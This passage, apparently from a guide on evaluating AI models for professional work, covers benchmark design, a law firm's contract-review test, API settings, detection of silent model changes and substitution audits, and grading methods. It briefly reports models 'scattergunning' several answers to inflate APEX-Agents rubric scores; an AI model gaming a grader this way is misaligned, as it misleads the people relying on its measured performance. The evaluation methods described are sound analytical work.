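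| GDPx | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 26 November 2026 | 12.0% | Depends on the domain; all or nothing in law and finance |
| DAYJOB Tax | 10.8% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 27 October 2026 | 9.2% | The answer meets at least 95% of the criteria |

The GDPval figure is more than a year older than most of the others, so it is of little use for judging current models. But the figures for Opus 5.5 range from 9 to 74 per cent, and that difference cannot be due to age.

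Much of the difference comes from which tasks the makers chose. Kan and colleagues aimed to write tasks that the best models would solve less than a fifth of the time. When they launched GDPx on 1 November, nearly every model scored zero in law and finance. Such low scores leave room to measure progress, but they don't mean that models fail at nearly all legal work.

Agents' Last Exam shows how much the choice of tasks can affect a score within one benchmark. It sorts tasks into three levels of difficulty, and in June 2026 OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 38.1 per cent of the easiest group, 22.7 per cent of the middle one and none of the hardest. The overall score can also change when the task list is revised. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* gives Opus 5.5 a pass rate of 38.2 per cent on an earlier list of 147 public tasks, compared with 43.4 per cent on the 122 tasks of version 1.1. The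 model and the software around it had the same names both times, so the change in tasks is probably the main reason for the difference, though chance may have played a part.

The pass mark matters just as much. If a model must meet every criterion to pass a task, meets each one 90 per cent of the time, and makes independent errors, it will pass 66 per cent of tasks with four criteria (0.9⁴) but only 12 per cent of tasks with twenty (0.9²⁰). Real errors tend to occur together, which makes the drop less steep. The leader on Agents' Last Exam passes 45.9 per cent of tasks outright but scores 77.4 per cent with partial credit. Partial credit is the more useful measure for a lawyer who will finish the work herself, while a firm that wants to send the result straight to a client needs the pass rate.

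GDPval uses a different kind of standard, since it compares the model's work with a person's. A model can lose that comparison and still produce something usable. When other experts looked at a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 29 per cent as bad or catastrophic, and about 3 per cent as catastrophic. (The experts also disagreed with each other fairly often about which version was better.)

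A rubric that checks only whether the right answer is present can reward a model for listing several answers. In July 2026 Mercor noticed that some models were raising their APEX-Agents scores this way when the files supported only one answer. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) call this "scattergunning" in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*. The new version of the test gives such responses zero and warns models in advance. It keeps only 240 tasks, 80 for each profession, after three rounds of checks that each has one correct answer. Scores rose overall despite the stricter marking, because the tasks were clearer. The top score was 24.0 per cent in January 2026, on the original 480 tasks, and is 82.4 per cent on the new version, so the rise reflects changes to the test as well as better models.

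The law firm could make the same mistake by counting only the change-of-control clauses a model misses. A model that copied out every clause in every contract would miss none, so the firm has to count false entries too.

Refusals also lower some scores, because GDPx counts a task as failed if the model maker's safety filters block it. This sometimes happens in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Counting blocked tasks as failures is fair to a customer who needs the work done, but misleading as a measure of what the model could do without the filters.

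### Using a test that someone else built

An existing benchmark would save the firm a lot of work if it covered the right task. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* suggests that most professions have no such benchmark. Mercor had a language model match the tasks in 29 benchmarks to those in O*NET, and counted an O*NET task as covered if at least five benchmark tasks matched it. Even with this low threshold, only 924 of 18,797 O*NET tasks were covered, and only 208 of 923 occupations had any covered tasks. Mercor estimates that Americans spend about 90 per cent of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage.

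The real figure is probably less extreme. Mercor left out benchmarks that leading models have already mastered and limited the number for each group of jobs. It acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower. Still, the pattern is believable. The benchmarks cover lawyers' tasks well but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks.

A benchmark that covers many fields may also have few tasks in each. Agents' Last Exam has tasks in 55 fields, but only 2 of the 122 tasks in version 1.1 are legal. Other benchmarks are closer to the firm's work. Harvey LAB, from the legal AI company Harvey, has 1,749 tasks in 24 areas of legal practice, and RedlineBench has 140 tasks based on three contract negotiations. In both, the model has to produce legal documents such as memos or marked-up contracts, so neither measures how often a model overlooks change-of-control clauses.

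For a reader who has found a relevant benchmark, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, offer a way to judge it. Their method, BenchRisk, lists 57 ways in which a benchmark can mislead someone making a decision, and 196 measures that reduce the danger. It groups the problems under five headings:

- **Comprehensiveness:** do the tasks cover the use that the benchmark is meant to represent?
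- **Intelligibility:** will the reader understand what the score means?
- **Consistency:** would a repeat of the test give a similar score?
- **Correctness:** does something push the score in one direction?
- **Longevity:** will the score still mean the same thing next year?

Each problem has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1. Its risk is the severity times the likelihood. For example, developers who can run a test as often as they like may tune their models to it. This problem has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access cuts the likelihood to 0.3, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gets 0.56 points. The points under each heading become a score out of 100.

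McGregor and colleagues applied this to 26 benchmarks. Longevity was the most common weakness. Only two benchmarks scored above 28 for it, mainly because academics publish their questions so that others can repeat the work. Sixteen had no safeguard against defining their subject more broadly than they could cover.

The exact scores warrant some caution. The severities are expert guesses, and when five reviewers checked one benchmark separately, they all agreed on only 117 of the 196 measures. The benchmark with the highest average, AILuminate, shares an author with BenchRisk. None of the five professional benchmarks in the table above was among the 26. The list of problems is more useful than the ranking, because the firm can use it to check any benchmark that a salesperson mentions.

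It should also ask how the test maker earns money. Mercor runs benchmarks and sells training data, and its paper *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* advertises more than 50,000 ready-made tasks from the same network of experts. Surge AI also sells training data. Snorkel AI, another data company, helps fund Agents' Last Exam, and 14 specialist data companies supplied the tasks for GDPx. OpenAI's models compete on its own benchmark, GDPval, although a rival's model came first in the results it published.

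These companies produce so many of the benchmarks because they know how to find experts and write difficult tasks. But a low score on a hard test also suggests that developers need more training data, which these companies can sell. Mercor's map of missing coverage, for example, also shows what Mercor could sell next. A developer who buys practice tasks from the same experts may end up with a model that does better on the test than on other work. This doesn't prove that a score is wrong, but it is a reason to ask who wrote the tasks, who has bought similar ones, and which tasks are secret. It isn't always clear which tasks are secret. Mercor describes the whole of APEX-Agents as openly available and, further down the same page, describes the full set as private.

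### The firm's 300 contracts

Suppose the firm's lawyers read 6,000 loan, lease and supply contracts in English last year. The firm lists all of them, including those from purchases that fell through, because a troublesome clause may have been the reason. It also keeps the poor scans, since the model will have to handle them in real use. Some clients may not let the firm send their contracts to an outside company. The firm should record which contracts it leaves out for this reason, in case they differ from the rest.

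A program then picks 300 at random using stratified sampling, which draws from each type in proportion to its share of the work. This prevents partners from swapping a dull contract for a more interesting one.

Two lawyers read each contract independently to prepare the correct answers, and a third settles any disagreement. The lawyers' original reports from last year can help but shouldn't serve as the answer key, because whoever wrote them may have missed a clause. At half an hour per contract, the two readers would need 300 hours between them, which is likely to be the largest cost of the test.

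The result might look like this:

| Type | Read last year | In the test | Contain a clause | Model's answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 3,000 | 150 | 80 | 141 (94%) |
| Lease | 1,800 | 90 | 65 | 81 (90%) |
| Loan | 1,200 | 60 | 55 | 48 (80%) |
| Total | 6,000 | 300 | 200 | 270 (90%) |

The firm's claim is about contracts that contain a clause, so only the 200 in the fourth column can support it. The other 100 show how often the model lists a clause that isn't there.

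The mix of contract types affects the overall score. If the firm had tested 100 contracts of each type and the model's accuracy on each type had stayed the same, the model would have got 264 right, or 88 per cent. With 200 loans and 50 of each other type, it would have got 252, or 84 per cent. A firm can include extra loan agreements to measure the most dangerous errors more precisely, as long as it weights each type by its true share when it calculates the overall rate.

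Random sampling can miss rare cases. If an unusual form of clause appears in one contract out of 200, there is a 22 per cent chance that none of the 300 sampled contracts will contain it. The firm can therefore ask its lawyers for another 40 contracts that they remember as difficult or costly, such as one where a side letter contains the lender's right to repayment or an amendment removes the clause. If the files contain too few of these, a lawyer can add a clause to a copy of a real contract and ask a colleague whether it looks plausible. The firm should report these results separately, as a count out of 40, because adding them to the 300 would make the overall failure rate meaningless.

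It also needs perhaps 50 more contracts for trying out different instructions. If it used the 300 for this, it would gradually adjust the instruction to suit those contracts, and the final score would be higher than the model would get on new ones.

The firm should keep the 300 contracts and their answers away from the companies that want to sell it a model. It can't keep the contracts completely secret, because every test through an API sends them to the model's maker. But it can keep the answer key private and check whether its agreement with the maker forbids storing the contracts or training on them. Public benchmarks also have leaked questions, on a larger scale. Agents' Last Exam keeps about 90 per cent of its tasks private and replaces some of the public ones about every six months.

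The firm can likewise replace some of its contracts each year with a random draw from recent purchases. When it does, it should run the current model on both the old and new sets. If the score falls from 90 to 86 per cent, the firm can then tell whether the new contracts are harder or the service has got worse.

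## Fixing which system is being tested

Rerunning the old contracts will show whether the service has got worse only if the firm sends them in the same way as before. The firm is testing a whole product, including the maker's hidden instructions, filters and default settings, and it can control only some of these. Before the test, it should fix every setting it can, record them, and plan to use the same settings in real work.

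### Chat window or API

The lawyers could paste contracts into a chat window, or the firm's software could send them through the API. The answers can differ even when both use the same model. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and the API, each with web search on and off. They asked each question three times in each set-up, for a total of 4,812 responses. The questions came from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, which covers several kinds of safety.

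| Correct answers | BBQ, no search | BBQ, search | SafetyBench, no search | SafetyBench, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API | 81.9% | 77.8% | 88.5% | 80.6% |
| Chat | 79.1% | 75.9% | 85.9% | 84.4% |

Without search, chat scored almost three points lower than the API on both SafetyBench and BBQ, though the BBQ gap could be due to chance. Search lowered every score, and it lowered the API's SafetyBench score so much that chat came out ahead. Anyone who had tested only one combination of interface and search setting would have drawn the wrong conclusion about another.

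Much of the variation was random. On BBQ without search, two API runs of the same question disagreed 8.9 per cent of the time and two chat runs 10 per cent, while an API run and a chat run disagreed 13 per cent of the time. The two products differed more in their citations. With search on, only 4 per cent of the web pages they cited for a typical question appeared in both. The study put multiple-choice questions to one model, and web search probably helps little with questions about stereotypes, so it is weak evidence that search harms other work. The differences between the products are still a good reason for the firm to test the one its lawyers will use.

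The company running the model also matters, because several companies may sell access to the same model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. In the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, but on Amazon's service the share never rose above 0.18 per cent.

### The other settings

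The next choice is which version of the model to test. Encarnación and colleagues used an API name ending in "latest", which lets OpenAI move customers to a newer model without the customers changing anything. They collected all their responses within a week, so this mattered little. But a firm that ran its tests under such a name in March and still used the name in June could be relying on a model it had never tested. A dated name is safer, although Michaelov and colleagues warn that makers don't fully guarantee which model it refers to.

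Reasoning effort controls how much working the model does before it answers. More effort usually gives better answers but costs more and takes longer. If the firm leaves the setting at its default, the maker can change it. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium on 4 March 2026 because long waits made the screen seem frozen. Users complained that the tool had become less intelligent, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. It then set a higher default for Opus 4.7 than for its other models, so two models at "default" may not do comparable amounts of work. The API kept working as before, which is one reason to prefer it.

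Tools such as web search can also change the result. Everything the firm needs is in the contract and its amendments, so search adds little, and a query could reveal a client's name or a planned purchase. If the firm tests with search on but works with it off, or the reverse, the score is for a system the firm doesn't use.

The prompt includes the firm's own instruction and, in many products, a hidden one from the maker. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic instructed Claude Code to keep its final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one test in a later, broader set showed a 3 per cent drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days after introducing it. A limit like that could do more damage to the firm's task, since a full list of clauses from a long loan agreement may not fit in 100 words.

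Randomness depends mainly on a setting called temperature. The model gives each possible token *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the system chooses that token with probability

*P<sub>i</sub>* = e^(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e^(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose the model leans towards "yes" by 0.55 to 0.45 at a temperature of 1. At 0.1 the probability of "yes" rises to 0.88, and at zero the system always picks the top token. A test at zero would therefore hide how close the decision was, and lawyers working at a temperature of 1 would get "no" almost half the time. Even at zero, identical requests can produce different answers, because the provider processes many customers' requests together and the mix slightly affects the arithmetic. The firm should test at the temperature it will use.

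Limits on length and time cause errors that look like the model's own. If the output limit cuts off a list of contract clauses halfway, the missing clauses count as oversights. On some services, hidden reasoning also counts toward that limit. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that providers of the same model may accept different lengths of input, so the end of a long contract could be cut off on one service but not on another.

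The firm also needs a rule that it can resend a contract when the connection fails, but not because the answer looks poor. If the model finds a clause 90 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, keeping the better of two attempts would raise that to 99 per cent, a rate the lawyers would never see in practice.

All of this belongs in a log, along with the complete inputs and outputs, the time of each request and the version of the firm's own software. The International Network also advises labelling each run as a trial or a final test, so that nobody later reports the wrong one. Publishing the main choices takes little space. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, one table gives the number of questions, the number of repeats and the use of tools for all nine tests in the company's index. The firm's own record might be:

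| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Access | The maker's own API |
| Version | Full dated name |
| Reasoning effort | High, stated in every request |
| Tools | None; the firm's software turns scans into text |
| Instruction | Fourth draft, stored word for word |
| Temperature | 1.0, stated in every request |
| Limits | 8,000 tokens of output, ten minutes |
| Retries | Two after a failed connection, none after an answer |

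### Best performance or typical use

The first draft of the firm's instruction might ask only for a list of change-of-control clauses. A later draft could define the term and tell the model to check definitions, side letters and amendments. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings so that a test shows what a model can do. How far to take it depends on the claim the test is meant to support.

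A government institute that wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a computer network should look for the model's best performance. An attacker may spend weeks improving prompts, so a low score from a careless test would be falsely reassuring. The law firm wants to know what its lawyers will get on an ordinary day. It should put as much work into the instruction as it is willing to for daily use, then freeze it. If the lawyers will type their own requests instead, the firm should test with a sample of those, because a polished instruction would produce better results than the lawyers would get.

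The firm should improve the instruction using only the contracts it set aside for tuning. The International Network describes tuning on the final test items as one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests 2 to 5 items for early experiments, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning and 20 to 30 per cent for the final test. The firm's split of 50 contracts for tuning and 300 for the test is nearly the reverse. This is reasonable because 50 contracts are probably enough to improve one instruction, while estimating a failure rate takes many more.

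When a firm compares its current model with a rival, it must mark both the same way, but it need not give both the same instruction. Using one instruction for both shows how well the rival would do if the firm switched models and changed nothing else. Spending equal effort on a separate instruction for each shows which model would be better if the firm also adapted its instruction. It would be unfair to spend two weeks refining an instruction for one model, give the same words to the rival, and conclude that the rival is less capable.

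### When the model refuses

A contract for the supply of dangerous chemicals might set off a safety filter, so that the firm gets a refusal instead of a list. GDPx counts such refusals as failures, and Kan and colleagues report that filters lowered the overall scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They also published a ranking that leaves out the three areas that filters affect. This makes the rest of the comparison fairer, but it also discards the tasks in those areas that the models did complete. For a customer with cybersecurity work, the filters may determine which model to choose. Kan and colleagues rate Muse Wonder Full as clearly the best available model for that work.

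Encarnación and colleagues instead left refusals out of their accuracy figures. They had only six refusals, so this made almost no difference. With more refusals, it could make a model look better than it is, because a model that refused every difficult contract would be scored only on the easy ones. If 6 of the law firm's 30 wrong answers had been refusals, leaving them out would raise the score from 90 per cent to 91.8 per cent (270 out of 294).

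A refusal leaves the law firm with work to do, but the lawyer can see that the model has refused and will read the contract herself. A list with a clause missing looks just like a complete one. The firm should therefore report right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and leave refusals out of the count of missed clauses as long as a lawyer always picks them up. It also has to make sure that its software recognises refusals. If a filter stops an answer halfway and the software files the partial list as finished, the clauses the model had not yet listed will be missed.

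Refusals are not always repeatable either. In the study by Encarnación and colleagues, most of the questions that ChatGPT refused at least once were refused in only one of three runs. Sending the contract again may work, but if the firm allows retries in the test, it has to allow them in real use too.

### Changes after the test

In 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing Over Time?* by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou drew wide attention to changes in hosted models. It reported large swings in GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores on prime numbers between March and June of that year. Many people took it to show that GPT-4 had become less capable.

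The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that this confused behaviour with ability. The original test contained only prime numbers, so a model that went from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "not prime" would fall from almost full marks to almost none, even though it could not tell the two apart in either month. The criticism is right about ability, but a change in behaviour can still harm a customer. If a new version writes clause numbers in a format that the firm's software cannot read, the firm loses those answers and needs to repair its software rather than look for a better model.

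The 2023 study compared versions that OpenAI had openly labelled as different. The best evidence on silent changes comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025). *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* monitored 189 endpoints, each a single model offered by one provider, for more than four months. Every hour, the researchers sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens of the reply. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compared the averages of neighbouring 24-hour periods and flagged only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual range.

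They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 involved open-weight models, which other companies often host, and none involved OpenAI's own 19 endpoints. That is mildly encouraging for users of closed models, but the method works only where the API returns token probabilities. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, did so. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025. No provider confirmed the changes. Two declined to give details and two did not reply.

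Makers sometimes report faults, usually after customers have noticed. The misrouting of Sonnet 4 requests was one of three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025. Anthropic admits that its evaluations missed the decline users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early notices may not help much. When OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on 27 October, its first update gave no cause and did not make clear whether the answers were worse or only slower.

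### Checking for a substituted model

A provider could also save money by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Asking the model what it is does not settle the matter. Cai and colleagues told several models in a hidden instruction that they were Meta's LLaMA, and most of them went along with it. A substitution audit looks for statistical traces in the answers instead. The audit in Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), *API-TAIL*, works like this:

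1. The auditor sends, say, 200 ordinary prompts to the service and keeps one answer to each.
2. She runs her own copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising it finds each token of each answer. The surprise is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability her copy gives that token.
3. For each answer, she subtracts the surprise that the model would expect from its own writing, adds up the differences, and divides by their standard deviation. The result, *z*, is near zero for a typical answer.
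4. She finds the one temperature at which the *z* scores of all 200 answers add up to roughly zero. This allows for honest differences in settings, which tend to shift the whole batch.
5. She counts the answers whose *z* is still above 3. If there are more than an honest service would be likely to produce, she flags the service.

The researchers set the limit in the last step by running the advertised model themselves under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, they found the count that it exceeded only 5 per cent of the time. They used the highest of these counts as the limit, which came to between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

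The audit's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 ordinary endpoints serving two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. The researchers then mixed in answers from other models to measure the audit's power, which is its chance of catching a real substitution. When a substitute wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the audit caught it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups, and the median was 99 per cent. The audit was much weaker against the previous release of the same model. In one set-up with long answers, it almost never detected that release, even when the release wrote a quarter of the answers.

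An alarm does not prove fraud: one provider discloses that it adds its own hidden instructions to the model, and the audit flagged it 79 per cent of the time with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. Still, an audit takes only a few minutes on a specialised chip and costs less than $0.16 in API fees, so it would be worth running on an open-weight model that another company hosts. It cannot check the law firm's closed model, because the second step needs the weights, which only the maker (or a host it trusts) has.

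### Using earlier answers as the reference

Without the weights, the firm can still compare the service's current outputs with its earlier ones. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to produce either of two first tokens. Even a tiny change to the model will usually shift its output toward one of them.

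To find such prompts, they send many short random inputs three times each at temperature zero and keep those that produce different answers. They then send each chosen prompt 50 times and record how often each answer appears. Later they send five of the prompts three times each and compare the answers with that record. Suppose each prompt used to give "A" half the time and "B" half the time. If nothing has changed, a prompt will still give three identical answers a quarter of the time. All five will do so only about once in a thousand tests, so that result strongly suggests a change.

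The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The provider's public log confirms one of them. On 29 January, Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model with twice as many weights, so specifying an exact version number did not guarantee that users got that version. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint.

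The live trials covered only cheap endpoints, and the method failed on two where the API hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. The APIs for many leading closed models also hide the reasoning. The method detects changes too small to matter to a lawyer, and it doesn't show whether the answers have got better or worse. An alarm is therefore a reason to test the service on some contracts, but isn't enough reason to stop using it.

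### The firm's re-test schedule

The firm can use 30 of the 50 contracts from tuning the instruction for its regular check, which avoids reusing the main 300. It sends six each working day rather than all 30 on Monday, because a fault like Anthropic's may affect only some requests at some hours. The contracts go through the same software as live work because a dishonest provider could save the genuine model for prompts it recognises as a test, as Cai and colleagues point out.

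A weekly test of 30 contracts will reveal a collapse in accuracy but may miss a gradual decline. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will make seven or more errors in about 2.6 per cent of weeks. If accuracy fell to 80 per cent, the firm would still see that many in only 39 per cent of weeks. The firm can do better by comparing each contract's result with earlier results for the same contract. Before live use begins, it runs the 30 contracts ten times and notes which ones the model gets right every time. If the model gets three of those wrong in the same week, someone should investigate, even if the total number of errors looks normal.

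The firm first checks the log for refusals, cut-off answers and changes in format. If none of these caused the errors and they recur on a second run, the firm runs the test on all 300 contracts, and its lawyers read every live contract in full until the result is in. The firm should take the same steps when its lawyers complain, since users noticed both of Anthropic's episodes before its tests detected them.

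The firm should also run the full test before every move to a new version, and whenever it changes its instruction, reasoning effort, document software or provider. If possible, it should run the old and new versions side by side before the maker retires the old one. The firm will probably have to replace models often. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October 2026 survey of people working on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, in which 47 per cent said their company had replaced the model in a working system in the past year. Of those, 70 per cent said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13 per cent said it took almost no effort. The firm should therefore start testing a replacement as soon as the maker announces a retirement date.

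## Grading expert work

Every number in the firm's test depends on how someone marked the answers. Its lawyers compared 300 lists of clauses with an answer key and marked 270 as right. The count for the same lists might have been 260 or 280 with a stricter rule, different lawyers or an automatic marker.

### Four ways to mark an answer

| Method | In the contract test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
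| Exact answer or code check | A program compares the clause numbers in the model's list with the key | Right answers in an unexpected form; work that has no single right answer |
| Expert's rubric | A lawyer goes through a written list of criteria | Qualities that nobody wrote down |
| Blind comparison | A lawyer reads the model's list and a colleague's, without labels, and picks the better one | Whether either list is good enough to use |
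| Model grader | A second language model applies the key or the rubric | Errors that a lawyer would catch and the grader does not |

A code check is cheap and gives the same mark every time, but it can be too literal. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose answer key gave the tension in a rope as (√6/18)*P*. The benchmark's automatic marker gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol zero for answering *P*/(3√6), which is the same quantity. A program would make the same mistake in the contract test if the key had "14.2(b)" and the model wrote "clause 14.2, paragraph (b)".

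One way to grade expert work is to ask for numerical answers. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, many of which have a formula as their answer. They gave the AI systems a value for each quantity, including some irrelevant ones, and compared only the final numbers. They did not use a language model to compare the formulas because that would add another source of error. But a matching number doesn't show that the reasoning was sound, and one of the 50 problems couldn't be converted to a numerical answer.

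Some benchmarks combine automated checks with rubrics. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, in which an AI agent works on patients' electronic records. A run succeeds only if a program confirms that the record contains the right changes and the agent's reasoning and notes also pass a rubric.

Blind comparison suits work without an answer key, such as a sales presentation, but it takes a lot of expert time, as in GDPval, and is hard to keep blind. GDPval removed model names from the files but left the style alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. The bigger problem for the law firm is that its claim is about missed clauses, and a comparison yields a win rate. The model could win even if both it and the colleague overlooked a lender's right to repayment.

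### A rubric for the contract test

A rubric breaks a large judgement into small ones. Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ProfBench*, asked professionals in finance, consulting, physics and chemistry to write 80 tasks that each require a report of several pages. For each task, the professional also wrote 15 to 60 criteria and weighted each from 1 (additional) to 4 (critical). One finance criterion is that the report says a breach of a fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The marker answers yes or no for each criterion, and the score is the weighted share that the report meets.

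Writing a rubric takes longer than it looks. Each ProfBench task took 10 to 20 hours, and reviewers asked for improvements to 41 per cent of the criteria. The firm's task is much simpler, so a short rubric with the same weights may be enough:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Lists every change-of-control clause in the contract and its amendments | If not, the whole answer fails |
| Lists nothing that is not a change-of-control clause | 4 |
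| Gives the document and clause number for each entry | 3 |
| Quotes the words that trigger each clause | 2 |
| Says who can act under each clause and what they can do | 1 |

An answer passes if it omits nothing and earns at least 7 of the 10 points. One false entry leaves at most 6 points, so the answer fails. A wrong clause number leaves 7 points, so the answer can still pass, and the lawyer can find the clause by searching for the quoted words. If the contract has no such clause, the correct answer is an empty list and only the second criterion applies.

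Even if the first criterion had a heavy weight of 4 points, a list that left out the lender's right to repayment could still pass with 10 points out of 14, or 71 per cent, just above the pass mark. The firm should also keep the marks for each criterion, so that it doesn't count an answer that failed because of a false entry as a missed clause.

The second criterion penalises something the answer should not contain, and medical rubrics use many such criteria. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, used 41,180 criteria from the medical benchmark HealthBench, about 30 per cent of which described content to avoid.

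### When the answer key is wrong

When Chandra and colleagues first graded TheoPhysEval, they marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved correctly. The physicists who supplied those problems rechecked them and found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. An automated review of the answers then found two problems whose wording left a convention open, so the answer key now accepts each convention that the systems used.

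Ansari and colleagues found such faults on a much larger scale. They asked physicists to examine apparent failures on six physics benchmarks and decide whether the model, the marking or the question was at fault. On the three benchmarks that draw on public exercises and exams, the model was at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. After the physicists had corrected the marking and repaired or removed faulty questions, GPT-5.6 Sol's scores changed like this:

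| Benchmark | Before | After | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 100 | 87 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 | 54 |

Part of each increase may come from the change in questions. But most of the increase on CritPt must come from the marking, because the model already scored 82.6 per cent on 56 of the original questions, with their wording unchanged, when the researchers marked its answers against solutions their own physicists worked out.

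The corrections tend to favour the models. For four of the six benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed on every attempt, so they could not find wrong answers that had originally been marked correct.

The law firm's lawyers would repeat this mistake if they rechecked the key only where the model disagreed with it. They should check those contracts, since the model may have found a clause that both readers missed. But they should also recheck a random sample of the 270 contracts where the model and the key agree, because any clause that both readers and the model overlooked would be in one of those. The firm can estimate how often its readers miss clauses by including, without telling them, some of the contracts to which a colleague has added a clause.

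Errors in the key also limit how high a meaningful score can be. Suppose the key is wrong for 6 of the 300 contracts. A flawless model would then score 294, or 98 per cent. A model that scored 299 would have to match at least five of the six errors, so the firm should be suspicious of that score.

### How often experts agree

A lawyer can settle whether a contract contains a clause by pointing to it, but experts have no such way to settle which of two business plans is better, so the grade depends partly on who gives it. Test makers measure how much grades vary between graders by having several experts judge the same work.

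The table below shows how closely experts agree with each other and how closely a model agrees with them. For OpenAI's HealthBench, physicians judged whether replies to health questions met 34 general criteria. *MeditronFO* (2026) and *Does the Citation Matter?* both tested model graders against those physicians' marks. The last row comes from *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tested whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research.

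| Benchmark | What the experts judged | Between experts | Between experts and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Which of two pieces of work is better | 70.8% | 65.7% |
| ProfBench | Whether a report meets a specific criterion | Kappa 0.912 | Macro-F1 0.792 |
| HealthBench | Whether a reply meets a general criterion | Macro-F1 0.672 | Macro-F1 0.698 (Gemma-4-31B), 0.707 (GPT-4.1) |
| TASTE | Which of two research proposals is better | 77% | 60% (Claude Fable 5) |

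The figures in different rows are not directly comparable. GDPval counts a half agreement when one expert calls a tie and the other picks a winner. Two people picking winners at random would agree 50 per cent of the time, so 70.8 per cent agreement is less impressive than it sounds. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23 per cent of their ratings.

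Kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*), where *A* is the observed agreement and *C* is the agreement expected by chance. If half of ProfBench's reports met a typical criterion, *C* would be 0.5 and a kappa of 0.912 would mean agreement on about 96 per cent of marks. Experts probably agree so often because the criteria are narrow. Their agreement doesn't prove that the criteria are the right ones, since another consultant might have written a different list.

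Macro-F1 penalizes a grader that marks every criterion as met. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". The F1 score for "met" combines the fraction of the grader's "met" marks that the experts shared with the fraction of the experts' "met" marks that the grader found. The score for "not met" is calculated the same way. Random marks would get a macro-F1 of about 0.5 at best.

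On HealthBench, both models agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other. Each physician has personal grading habits, so a grader whose marks stay close to the average will match a randomly chosen physician more often than another physician would. The higher agreement therefore doesn't mean the models are better judges of medicine.

A simple calculation shows what disagreement means for the best possible score. Suppose that every GDPval comparison has one correct verdict, that there are no ties, and that each expert is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

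*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.708

This gives a *p* of about 0.82, so a perfect grader would agree with a single expert only 82 per cent of the time, and a grader that reached 95 per cent would be copying that expert's mistakes. On the same assumptions, GDPval's model grader is correct about 74 per cent of the time, which is 8 points below the experts, although the agreement figures differ by only 5. A majority of three experts would be correct about 92 per cent of the time, which is a good reason to use three.

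If experts disagree because their tastes differ and there is no correct verdict, adding more experts makes the average score more stable but no more accurate. Evaluators should then report whose preferences the score represents.

### Judging research proposals

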